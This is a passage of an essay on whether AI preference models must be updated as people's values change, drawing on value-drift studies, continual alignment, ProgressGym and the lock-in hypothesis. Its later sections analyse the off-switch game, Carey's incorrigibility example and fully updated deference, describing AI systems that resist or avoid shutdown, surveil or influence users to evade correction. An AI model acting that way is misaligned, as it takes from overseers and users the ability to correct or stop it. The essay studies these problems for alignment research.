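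New comparisons are the easiest of these to collect, but they may not change a model's values much. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Training on example answers changed the models' positions substantially and quickly. When the researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the model's chance of taking a neutral position on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9 percent of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, became 15 percentage points more likely to support immigration and hardly more likely to be neutral.

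Later training on a standard set of comparisons usually changed these positions less, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so the model learns little about values from the choice between them. When they made pairs of answers that clearly disagreed, training on those pairs could change the model's positions. A company that wants to update a model's values therefore has to ask people to compare answers that express different values.

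Old judgements can also pass from one model to the next. Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers. So a developer who uses those conversations today is partly training on decisions that OpenAI made about an older model.

### How far a society can move

Few attitudes have changed as much as American opinion on same-sex marriage. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent of adults in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022 and has since fallen to 65 percent.

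Suppose developers had asked people in each of these years to choose between an answer supporting legal same-sex marriage and one opposing it, and people had chosen in line with the polls. Under the "noisily rational" formula, the gap in reward between the two answers is the logarithm of the odds:

| Year | Share choosing the supportive answer | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | −0.99 |
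| 2022 | 71% | +0.90 |
| 2026 | 65% | +0.62 |

A model trained to maximise a reward based on judgements from 1996 would generate arguments against same-sex marriage. If it were still in use in 2022, most of its users would disagree with those arguments.

Over a few years, the error is much smaller. A model trained on judgements from 2022 would be off by six points today. The error would be larger for some groups, since support among Republicans fell from 55 to 37 percent while support among Democrats stayed at 87 percent. Companies usually replace their leading models within a few years, which corrects some of the error, but a new model can still learn from old data. The experiments that Bhatia and colleagues published in 2025 used datasets from 2023, and the training text goes back much further.

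### Giving recent judgements more weight

One technical response is to keep the old comparisons but count them for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose people preferred answer $a_i$ to answer $a_i'$ for prompt $x_i$. DPO measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer:

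$$h_i(\theta) = \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid x_i)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i'\mid x_i)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this training, and $\tau$ sets the scale. Non-stationary DPO then minimises a weighted sum over all comparisons:

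$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(h_i(\theta)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns $h_i$ into a probability, $t_i$ is the time of the comparison, and $T$ is the present. The discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and as it approaches 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps and more than 99 percent of it in 100 steps.

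Son and colleagues tested this on a small Llama 2 model with three kinds of simulated change, each spread over 100 time steps. They measured how often the model ranked two answers as people would at the end of the period.

In one test, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The weighted method was right more than 60 percent of the time, and ordinary methods about 55 percent. In a second test, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and another labelled the later ones. The weighted method's advantage reached about 20 points when the switch was recent and reversed most of the labels. In a third, the labels shifted from favouring helpful answers to favouring safe ones, and the advantage was over 10 points when the shift was gradual. When preferences did not change, the weighted and ordinary methods did equally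 well. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

These results seem to conflict with Koren's finding that discounting old film ratings made predictions worse. The likely reason is that Son and colleagues simulated much larger changes. In their harshest test, every old label was wrong by the end, whereas people in 2005 still liked most of what they had liked in 2001. Real comparisons of chatbot answers are probably closer to the film ratings, because many of them concern things like clear writing and working code. In the test with two reward models, the weighted method had no clear advantage when the switch reversed 70 percent of the labels or fewer, and it's hard to think of a real population that has changed its mind about more than that.

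The researchers also had information that a developer would lack. They set $\gamma$ for the shift from helpfulness to safety using the date of the change, and their mathematical guarantee, which covers a simplified kind of model, assumes a known limit on how far preferences have moved. Halving the guaranteed error while allowing for drift takes about 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times for standard methods that assume fixed preferences.

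### Keeping safe behaviour while preferences change

The weighted loss discounts every old judgement at the same rate, so a comparison in which people rejected advice on robbing a shop loses weight as fast as one about marriage. If recent raters rewarded helpfulness over safety, the method would adapt to that change just as it adapted to the opposite one.

New training can weaken safe behaviour even when nobody's preferences have changed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that even harmless new data can have this effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the weakening as a form of forgetting, in which new training alters the parameters that safe behaviour depended on.

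*Continual alignment* means training a model on current preferences while preserving earlier behaviour that developers want to keep. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, summarise the approach in one formula (with $\mu$ here for their last weight):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{<t}) - \mu\,\mathcal{M}_{<t}$$

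The first term is the model's error on current preferences. The second grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of its earlier versions, and the optional third rewards the model for drawing on a stored record of past preferences. COPR, for example, keeps the model close to targets calculated from earlier rounds of training, while LifeAlign condenses past preferences into a long-term memory.

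The penalty $\mathcal{R}$ applies to all departures from past behaviour, so a large $\lambda$ preserves the model's outdated view of marriage along with its refusal to help a robber. Chen and colleagues distinguish *forgetting*, where a model loses behaviour that everyone still wants, from *conflict*, where a new preference contradicts an old one. Most existing methods deal only with forgetting. One promising design they suggest puts safety rules in a frozen part of the model and everyday preferences in a small part that developers can retrain. Someone would still have to decide which rules belong in the frozen part.

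Developers would also need to check that each update worked. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that current safety evaluations measure single moments, and calls for new ones that account for changing preferences and follow people's behaviour over time.

### Testing models on nine centuries of text

Human preference data for language models covers only a few years, which is too short to show how well these methods would handle slow moral change. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, laws and other texts from the 13th to the 21st century. They trained two Llama 3 models, one small and one large, on each century's texts to stand in for the people of that century. To compare values, they asked the models 5,104 questions and condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers.

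ProgressGym has three tests, in which each step represents a century:

- *Follow* measures how close an AI system stays to the values of the current century.
- *Predict* measures how close it comes to the values of later centuries as well.
- *Coevolve* also trains the stand-in people on the AI system's answers, then measures how close their values come to those of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues compared systems that retrained on each century's judgements with systems that extrapolated past trends and trained on the forecast. The table gives the better of two versions of each, one that built on the previous century's model and one that started from scratch. Higher scores are better, and the maximum on *Follow* is nine.

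| Approach | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain each century, with RLHF | 4.28 | 23.25 | 38.65 |
| Retrain each century, with DPO | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Forecast two centuries ahead, with RLHF | 6.75 | 29.49 | Failed |
| Forecast two centuries ahead, with DPO | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Forecasting did not reliably help. With DPO, systems that only tracked current values came slightly closer to future values than systems built to predict them. The system marked "Failed" could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

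The models may also be poor stand-ins for people of their periods. Qiu and colleagues found that they reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Each model started as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. Nearly all the historical documents are in English, and the older they are, the more they represent the few people who could write.

A more basic problem is that *Predict* and *Coevolve* count any later change in values as progress. Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming which direction is better, so these tests reward closeness to later values. Forecasts that assume a trend will continue can also go wrong. In polls, support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.7 points a year from 1996 to 2022. Extending that trend would have predicted about 78 percent for 2026, which is 13 points too high. Assuming no change since 2022 would have been off by only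 six points.

### When people and models learn from each other

*Coevolve* allows for the possibility that models influence the judgements that developers later train them on. Qiu studied this further with other colleagues in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), where they suggest that it could leave a whole population stuck with false or harmful beliefs. In their account, users tell a chat assistant what they think, and the company trains the next version on many such conversations. That version repeats the users' opinions to them, and they take this for independent support. They become more confident, and the company trains the following version on what they then say.

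Their mathematical model has one AI system and $N-1$ people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. The AI system gives each person's stated belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI system's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

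$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Below the threshold, everyone's own observations still lead them to the right answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross it, because everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. The threshold is easier to cross with more users, although people may give less weight to a belief pooled from millions of strangers. The proof concerns questions with a true answer, so it applies less directly to moral disagreements.

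Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority knew only what the people believed. They discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the people's opinions varied at first but ended up clustered near one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

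For evidence from real users, they used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 people over a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were, concentrating on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the hypothesis is right, variety should start to fall faster when a new version of GPT, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could study.

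Other results were less clear. Over the whole year, the variety of moral and political concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures of variety moved in the predicted direction after updates, but only two effects were statistically significant. The measures also track what people wrote about, not what they believed. If a new version is better at some popular task, more people may use it for that, and their messages will become more alike without anyone changing their mind. Qiu and colleagues say they do not yet know why the drops occurred.

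Still, under the hypothesis, updating has a drawback that the weighted loss and continual alignment do not account for. A frozen model learns nothing from its users, so $\lambda_1$ is zero and the loop cannot start. Frequent retraining on users' latest judgements keeps the loop going. Developers could weaken it by relying more on judgements from people who have not discussed the question with a chatbot, though such people will become harder to find.

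### How companies revise their written rules

Companies write the rules for their own models and can change them without waiting for users' feedback to shift. Anthropic sets out its rules for Claude in *Claude's Constitution*, which it describes as the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec.

Anthropic has replaced its rules less often than OpenAI, which first published the Model Spec in May 2024 and released several dated revisions in 2025 alone. Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that a main reason for the change was that Claude had trouble applying the old instructions to new situations. The new constitution therefore explains the reasons behind its guidance, though according to Anthropic's *Claude's new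 constitution* (2026), it also keeps some "hard constraints", which Claude should never break.

The two companies have also consulted different people, none of whom could require a change. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports that Anthropic sought comments from specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and theology, and from earlier Claude models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that two of the 15 outside reviewers named in the document are Catholic clergy. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people from several countries, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed some passages where the two differed. A survey is better evidence of what the public currently wants, while specialists may be more likely to notice where the public is mistaken.

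Anthropic says in its constitution that parts of the document may later look "deeply wrong", and promises to revise it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi asks for a firmer commitment, in which Anthropic would always consult the latest Claude Opus model and Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's main authors, before changing it, and would say publicly if it overruled either of them. According to the legal publication Lawfare, it is not yet clear whether outside reviewers will get any real authority.

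As thezvi points out, Anthropic's constitution and people's discussions of it will spread through the text that future models learn from. Revising the constitution does not remove the old version from that text, so a rule that Anthropic drops in 2028 could still influence a model it trains in 2030.

### Should today's judgements bind later generations?

People in every period have held moral beliefs that their descendants rejected, such as the belief that slavery was acceptable. We probably hold some ourselves, and we cannot tell which they are. If the systems that advise and teach most people keep expressing the beliefs of the 2020s, later generations may find it harder to notice our mistakes, even though nobody stops them from disagreeing. This is the argument for *progress alignment*, the aim of ProgressGym. Holding one user to their old preferences raises the same worry on a smaller scale.

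How much this matters depends on how strongly models influence people. A model that only leans towards older views might change few minds, as happened with the assistant that covertly argued against basic income. But people may use such models from childhood, and no experiment has lasted long enough to measure the effect.

One objection to updating models to follow public opinion is that opinion can change for the worse. Support for same-sex marriage rose for a quarter of a century and then fell. Whatever someone thinks of same-sex marriage, they have to regard one of these changes as a mistake, so they cannot believe that following public opinion always improves a model.

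The argument for updating models can hold even if later values are no better than ours, because we have no special authority over people who will know more than we do about their own circumstances and will have to live with the results. Freezing a model also protects poorly against moral decline, since it preserves whatever people believed at the time. Developers who froze a model in 1996 would have preserved opposition to same-sex marriage. These reasons support letting later generations revise the rules, which is different from retraining a model whenever opinion polls change.

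Developers would have less to update if models explained both sides of a disputed question instead of taking one. But people's views about which questions are open also change. Few people today would want an even-handed answer about slavery, though many readers in 1800 would have expected one.

Another objection is that some limits are valuable because they resist pressure. Anthropic does not want Claude to help anyone make a biological weapon, however good their argument seems. A warning system at a nuclear waste site should keep warning people even if a group wants it to stop. If enough complaints or low ratings could weaken such a limit, people who wanted to remove it could submit them in large numbers.

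But a limit can resist this kind of pressure without being permanent, as long as individual users and the latest batch of feedback can't change it. A company could still revise it through a slow public process: announcing the proposed change, giving its reasons, hearing objections from outsiders and waiting before acting. The delay would give a society time to reconsider, as waiting until morning does for Alice. A limit that nobody can revise would also preserve its authors' mistakes. If they worded a ban on help with dangerous viruses too broadly, it could obstruct vaccine research for as long as people used the model.

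The harm done by revising a rule slowly depends on the rule. At the speed American opinion on same-sex marriage was moving before 2022, a ten-year delay would have left a model about 17 points behind the public. That delay is hard to justify for a rule about how to discuss marriage, where a mistaken update would be easy to reverse. For the ban on helping with biological weapons, ten years of unnecessary caution would probably do much less harm than lifting the ban by mistake even once.

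## Whether updating is a requirement or a convenience

Many companies treat an up-to-date preference model as a matter of product quality, like loading speed. Microsoft's design guidelines, for example, advise designers to learn from users' actions over time and to let users say what they prefer. On this *convenience view*, a company that ignores such advice makes a worse product and may lose customers, but it does not wrong anyone.

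Updating is often a convenience rather than a requirement. If a music app keeps playing the folk songs that someone liked last year, the listener notices within minutes, loses very little and can switch to another app. Competition already gives the company a reason to update. Some people would also rather listen to a radio station that never adapts to them, and running one does them no wrong.

But this reasoning depends on low stakes, visible errors and being able to leave easily. Hayley Dawe could see that the baby advertisements were a mistake, but they caused her distress and she could not easily leave Facebook. An assistant with years of notes about someone is also hard to leave, because a new one would have to learn everything from scratch.

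### Why satisfied users may stay too long

Some users stay with an assistant because they don't notice that anything is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues describe a *trust trap*, in which people keep using an assistant because it matches their values, even though those values no longer suit their circumstances. At each step in their mathematical model, a person's values move with strength $w$ towards the values that would now serve them best, and with strength $\alpha$ towards the assistant's model of them.

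Suppose the assistant has a frozen model of the person's old values, which sit at 0 on a scale, and that values at 1 would now serve the person best. If we leave out friends' influence and random variation, the person settles where the two pulls balance:

$$V = \frac{w}{w + \alpha}$$

If the pulls are equally strong, the person gets halfway to 1. If the assistant's pull is four times as strong, they get only a fifth of the way. But people in the model are more likely to use an assistant that is close to their own values, so they are less likely to leave one that holds them back more. The chance that a person uses the assistant is $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's model of them. With $\gamma = 1$, the chance is 78 percent when the person gets halfway and 96 percent when they get a fifth of the way.

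Nobody has measured these strengths in real life, and the experiment on covert persuasion suggests that an assistant's influence on political opinions may be weak. Still, the model shows why customer loyalty does not prove that a company's preference models are current.

### The welfare argument

If the convenience view sometimes fails, some other argument has to show that updating is a duty. The simplest concerns harm:

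1. A system that acts on outdated preferences will predictably do things that people no longer want.
2. Some of these actions harm them.
3. People who can prevent predictable harm to others at a reasonable cost ought to do so.
4. Therefore, builders ought to update preference models where outdated preferences would cause harm.

This argument covers advertising after a pregnancy loss, even though the advertising system works for advertisers rather than for the women who see the advertisements. It does not cover slightly worse film recommendations.

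However, acting on someone's current preferences is not always good for them. Khosrowi and Beck point out that researchers commonly justify recommenders by assuming that people are better off when they get what they prefer. They argue that this assumption relies on old economic theories that decades of behavioural research have contradicted. If they are right, companies cannot use the same assumption to show that updating makes people better off.

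Suppose a football fan starts betting during a bad month and soon clicks on every set of odds they see. A recommender with an outdated profile of the fan would show them match reports, while one with a current profile would show them more bets. The outdated profile is probably better for them. The welfare argument therefore supports updating only when updating prevents harm, and sometimes counts against it.

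### The authority argument

People can also have a complaint when an outdated model does them no harm. Suppose Helen told her assistant to renew the lease on her flat every year. In March she tells it that she has decided to move, but it renews the lease anyway. Even if rents then rise and she can sublet the flat at a profit, the assistant has committed her to something she had decided against. The argument for updating is then:

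1. People are entitled to revise their own aims.
2. Someone who lets a system act in their name gives it permission to pursue their aims, including any revisions they make.
3. A system that ignores a revision acts in their name without their permission.
4. Therefore, whoever runs such a system ought to make it respond to revisions.

It matters that Helen told the assistant. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about shutting down AI systems. A system that cares about respecting human preferences might be indifferent between blocking its off button and leaving it alone if nobody has asked it to shut down. Once somebody has asked, it should no longer be indifferent, because blocking the button would defy the request. Similarly, renewing Helen's lease before she had said anything would have been a mistake, but renewing it afterwards overrides her.

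The authority argument therefore supports acting on what people say much more strongly than guessing what they have decided. If the assistant noticed Helen looking at houses and gave up her lease without asking, it would override her too. There is also an exception for people like Alice, who asked in advance that her later requests for fast food not count.

The argument applies only to systems that act in someone's name, such as an assistant that signs contracts, sends messages or spends money. A film recommender doesn't do this, and an advertising system acts in the advertiser's name.

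### The correction argument

A further argument applies before anyone's preferences have changed:

1. Any preference model may be wrong, and it becomes more likely to be wrong as it ages.
2. People can often correct it, but only if the system consults them or accepts their corrections.
3. A system that treats its model as finished has no reason to do either.
4. Therefore, builders ought not to make systems that treat their preference models as finished.

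*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known defence of the third premise. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is uncertain. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows what that is.

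Suppose Helen's assistant is about to renew her lease, and she has not yet told it whether she wants to move. Renewing is worth +2 to her if she still wants to stay and −6 if she has changed her mind. There is a 20 percent chance that she has.

| | She wants to stay (80%) | She has changed her mind (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew without asking | +2 | −6 | 0.4 |
| Ask first | +2 | 0 | 1.6 |
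| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth 1.2 more than renewing without asking, because it avoids the 20 percent chance of losing 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, the gain from asking over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,0.8 \times 2,\ 0.2 \times 6\,\} = 1.2$$

The first number is how much better asking is than doing nothing, and the second is how much better it is than acting. As long as the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, both numbers are above zero, so asking is its best option.

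Now suppose the assistant has a frozen model, in which Helen certainly wants to stay. It calculates that renewing and asking are each worth 2, so asking gains nothing. If there is a 5 percent chance that she would say no by mistake, asking is worth only 1.9, and the assistant will renew without asking. In reality, renewing without asking is still worth only 0.4 on average, but the assistant's calculation does not show the loss.

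An assistant that allows for change can tolerate many more mistakes from Helen. With the correct 20 percent estimate, asking her remains the better choice until she answers wrongly about 43 percent of the time. A system should not consult everyone, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

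Asking also takes people's time. When acting is the best alternative, the gain from asking is the chance of a change multiplied by the loss if the system misses it. If $p$ is that chance, $L$ is the loss and $c$ is the cost of interrupting someone, the system should ask when

$$pL > c$$

For a film recommendation, $L$ is so small that asking is rarely worthwhile, even when there is a good chance that the person's taste has changed. This is another reason the convenience view works for films. A system that greatly overestimates $p$ would also be a nuisance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

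### When the system starts from wrong assumptions

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that making systems uncertain about what people want works only if the systems' other assumptions are right. This is an objection to the correction argument, which seems to show that builders need only create that uncertainty.

In Carey's example, an AI system can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows what the risky action is worth and advises the system. But one system in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it scores the disaster at +54 and takes the risky action whatever the human advises. This causes a disaster in 5 percent of all cases. Averaged over all cases, these disasters lose 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points the best outcome earns. Giving the human a shutdown command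 doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates a higher score for ignoring it.

If programmers instead force the system to obey the shutdown command, the human can again get a positive result, worth 0.9 on average. Even then, a faulty system may find a way to avoid situations where people can stop it. Programmers could compensate the system for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down, but in Carey's example this fails if avoiding the command brings even a small benefit.

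Carey assumes that the human's preferences stay the same. If they can change, the objection becomes stronger, because the system also needs the right assumptions about how and how often they change. Suppose Helen's assistant estimates a 2 percent chance that she has changed her mind, when the real chance is 20 percent. Its expected gain from asking is then only 0.12, so it won't ask if it counts an interruption as a loss of 0.2. Because it doesn't ask, it never gets the answers that would show its estimate is too low. A frozen model is the extreme case, with an estimate of zero.

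Builders should therefore not rely on a system's own estimate of its uncertainty to decide whether people can correct it. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. For Helen's assistant, an equivalent would be a "stop" command that cancels any planned action, whatever the model predicts she wants.

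### When the system has learned all it can

Even a system with good assumptions might stop deferring to people once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to the Berkeley research group of Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game.

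Suppose an AI system thinks that any of three goals might be the right one, and that its programmers know which. If they try to shut it down while it is pursuing one of these goals, their attempt is evidence that it has the wrong goal, so it seems to have good reason to let them. But it might do even better by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it has learned all it can, and then acting on its conclusion. After that, it has nothing more to learn from being corrected. A system that expects to reach this point may resist shutdown from the start.

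Arbital accepts that this would not matter if the system reliably learned the right goal, but it might become certain of a wrong one. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour and would presumably accept correction on it, but it has no doubts about the paperclips.

This objection is weaker when preferences keep changing, because evidence about what Helen wants today cannot settle what she will want next year. A system that expects such changes always has more to learn. Suppose the assistant knows for certain in January that she wants to stay, and that she has a 2 percent chance of changing her mind each month. By December, the chance that she has changed it is $1 - 0.98^{11}$, or about 20 percent, and asking is again worth 1.2.

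But change does not completely remove the objection. The assistant could avoid asking by watching Helen closely enough to detect every change, which would replace deference with surveillance. It could also make her easier to predict by discouraging her from changing, which is one way an influence incentive could arise. And change keeps a system uncertain only about things it thinks can change. If people's favourite colour changed every year, the AI in the example would ask about it every year and keep making paperclips.

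A recent mathematical result has a similar limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who share a reward over many rounds. Only the human knows what they want in each round, and the assistant has to work it out from what the human does. With the paper's practical algorithms, over enough rounds, the pair's average reward is at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved.

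The human's preferences may differ from round to round, but the guarantee holds only if the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on how well the assistant can learn. The guarantee doesn't cover real assistants, because their behaviour can affect what their users want.

Researchers have also tried to make systems accept correction without relying on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a system that is already trying to serve a human, which is hard to achieve. It proposes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. This would let people later change which of a person's preferences the system follows, but it would not settle which ones it should follow.

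Some evidence suggests that models won't automatically come to accept updates as they improve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how strongly language models preferred some outcomes to others, then tested how they valued futures in which those preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to large reversals. The study covered models from early 2025 or before and does not show that any of them acted to prevent a change. It also measured the models' own preferences, not their willingness to revise what they had recorded about a user.

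### Which changes should count

A system that accepts every update may accept changes it should not. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

For Ammann, whether a preference change is legitimate depends on how it came about, whatever the person ends up valuing. One person suspects there is more to jazz than they can hear, and goes to concerts until they love it. Another comes to love jazz because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on them. Both now love jazz, but only the concert-goer directed the change and could have stopped it at any point.

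This helps to distinguish Bob and Diana, who had identical scores. Diana can ignore her AI trainer's nudge to exercise, while seeing conspiracy theories once is enough to convert Bob.

Many real cases are less clear. Someone might start to love jazz because a recommender kept showing them videos about it. They didn't seek this out, but they could have stopped watching, unless the app made that difficult. We also get many of our tastes from parents and friends without directing the process. A system that had to investigate the origin of every preference before acting on it would need to know far more about people's lives than most of them would want.

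A company can reasonably assume that a change in someone's preferences is legitimate unless its own system helped cause it. The company can check this from its records of what the system showed or told the person, without investigating the rest of their life. If a new preference conflicts with one the person held firmly, the system can still follow the new one and point out the conflict. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests doing this for people who answer inconsistently but prefer to consider each case in detail.

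A static model can also prevent legitimate changes in preferences. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people in ways they cannot foresee. If an assistant chooses which job advertisements an accountant sees using only her existing ambitions, she may never see the teaching post that would have made her reconsider her career. Updating the model would not fix this, because she would have no new preference to record. The assistant has to show her some jobs that don't fit her profile.

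### Following the standards of a role

Because it is so hard to choose which preferences to follow, Tan and colleagues propose that a general assistant that helps someone for years should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. They think a learned reward function is good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can easily weigh quality against price.

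They say that developers already do something similar. When people compare a model's answers during training, they usually judge which answer is more helpful or truthful rather than report what they would want for themselves, so their judgements are evidence about a standard.

According to Tan and colleagues, a good assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants, or pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt somebody out of anger.

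On this account, keeping up with a person's changing preferences is part of the assistant's job. A human assistant who renewed Helen's lease without checking would be bad at the job, even if the guess turned out to be right. An assistant can also use this standard to decide what to do about the angry user without working out whether the anger reflects what the user really wants.

But reasonable people may disagree about what a good assistant would do. Some would say it should order Alice's burger, and others that it should remind her of her diet. The agreed standards can also go out of date, as can the written rules that companies publish for their models. The ideal of a good assistant also doesn't cover advertising, which would need its own standard.

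So role standards can make the duty to update more precise by setting out how much checking people are entitled to expect from each kind of system, but they do not replace that duty.

### Why people want predictable systems

Updating can be a nuisance even when it is accurate. Microsoft's guidelines also tell designers to "limit disruptive changes" when they update a system or when it adapts. If someone has read the same kind of news summary every morning for a year and their AI assistant rearranges it because they skipped a section twice, they have to work out what happened and how to undo it.

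Frequent silent updates also make a system harder to correct. If an assistant silently changes its behaviour after every conversation, users cannot tell which remark caused which change. They may stop trying to correct it, which would undermine the correction argument for updating.

This is a good reason to make fewer, more visible updates, but it does not justify freezing the model. An assistant that renews the lease every year is predictable, but that does not help Helen once she has decided to move. She needs to be able to predict that the assistant will do what she last told it. It can change its behaviour without surprising her if it announces the change, explains it and offers to reverse it.

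### Who has the duty and what it requires

The duty to update falls on the companies that build and run preference models, because they decide what to store, how long to use it and how people can correct it. If one company develops a model and another builds a product with it, the developer should make correction possible and the product company should offer it to users. People aren't obliged to tell these companies when their lives change. But if someone never mentioned a change and there was no good reason to prompt them about it, they have little ground to complain that the model doesn't reflect it.

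Updating is required when a system acts in someone's name, or when acting on an outdated preference could seriously harm a person who could not easily notice or avoid the harm. For other systems, such as a music app, updating is a convenience.

Where the duty applies, it requires four things:

1. When someone says that a preference has changed, the system should act on this wherever it uses the old preference, unless the person arranged beforehand for such a change not to count.
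2. Before doing something costly or hard to undo, the system should ask whether an old preference still holds, if the expected loss from getting it wrong is greater than the cost of interrupting.
3. If asking would itself be hurtful, as it could be after a pregnancy loss, the system should stop acting on the old preference when there is real doubt about it.
4. People should have a way to stop the system that works even if its preference model is wrong.

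The wording of the question matters too. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, though the figures were equivalent. A system that asks "Shall I renew your lease as usual?" likewise encourages a yes. "Do you want to stay another year or move?" is fairer and less likely to produce the answer the system already expected.

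None of this requires constant tracking. Helen's assistant only has to ask her once a year, early enough for her to give notice, and does not have to read her messages or watch for searches about houses.
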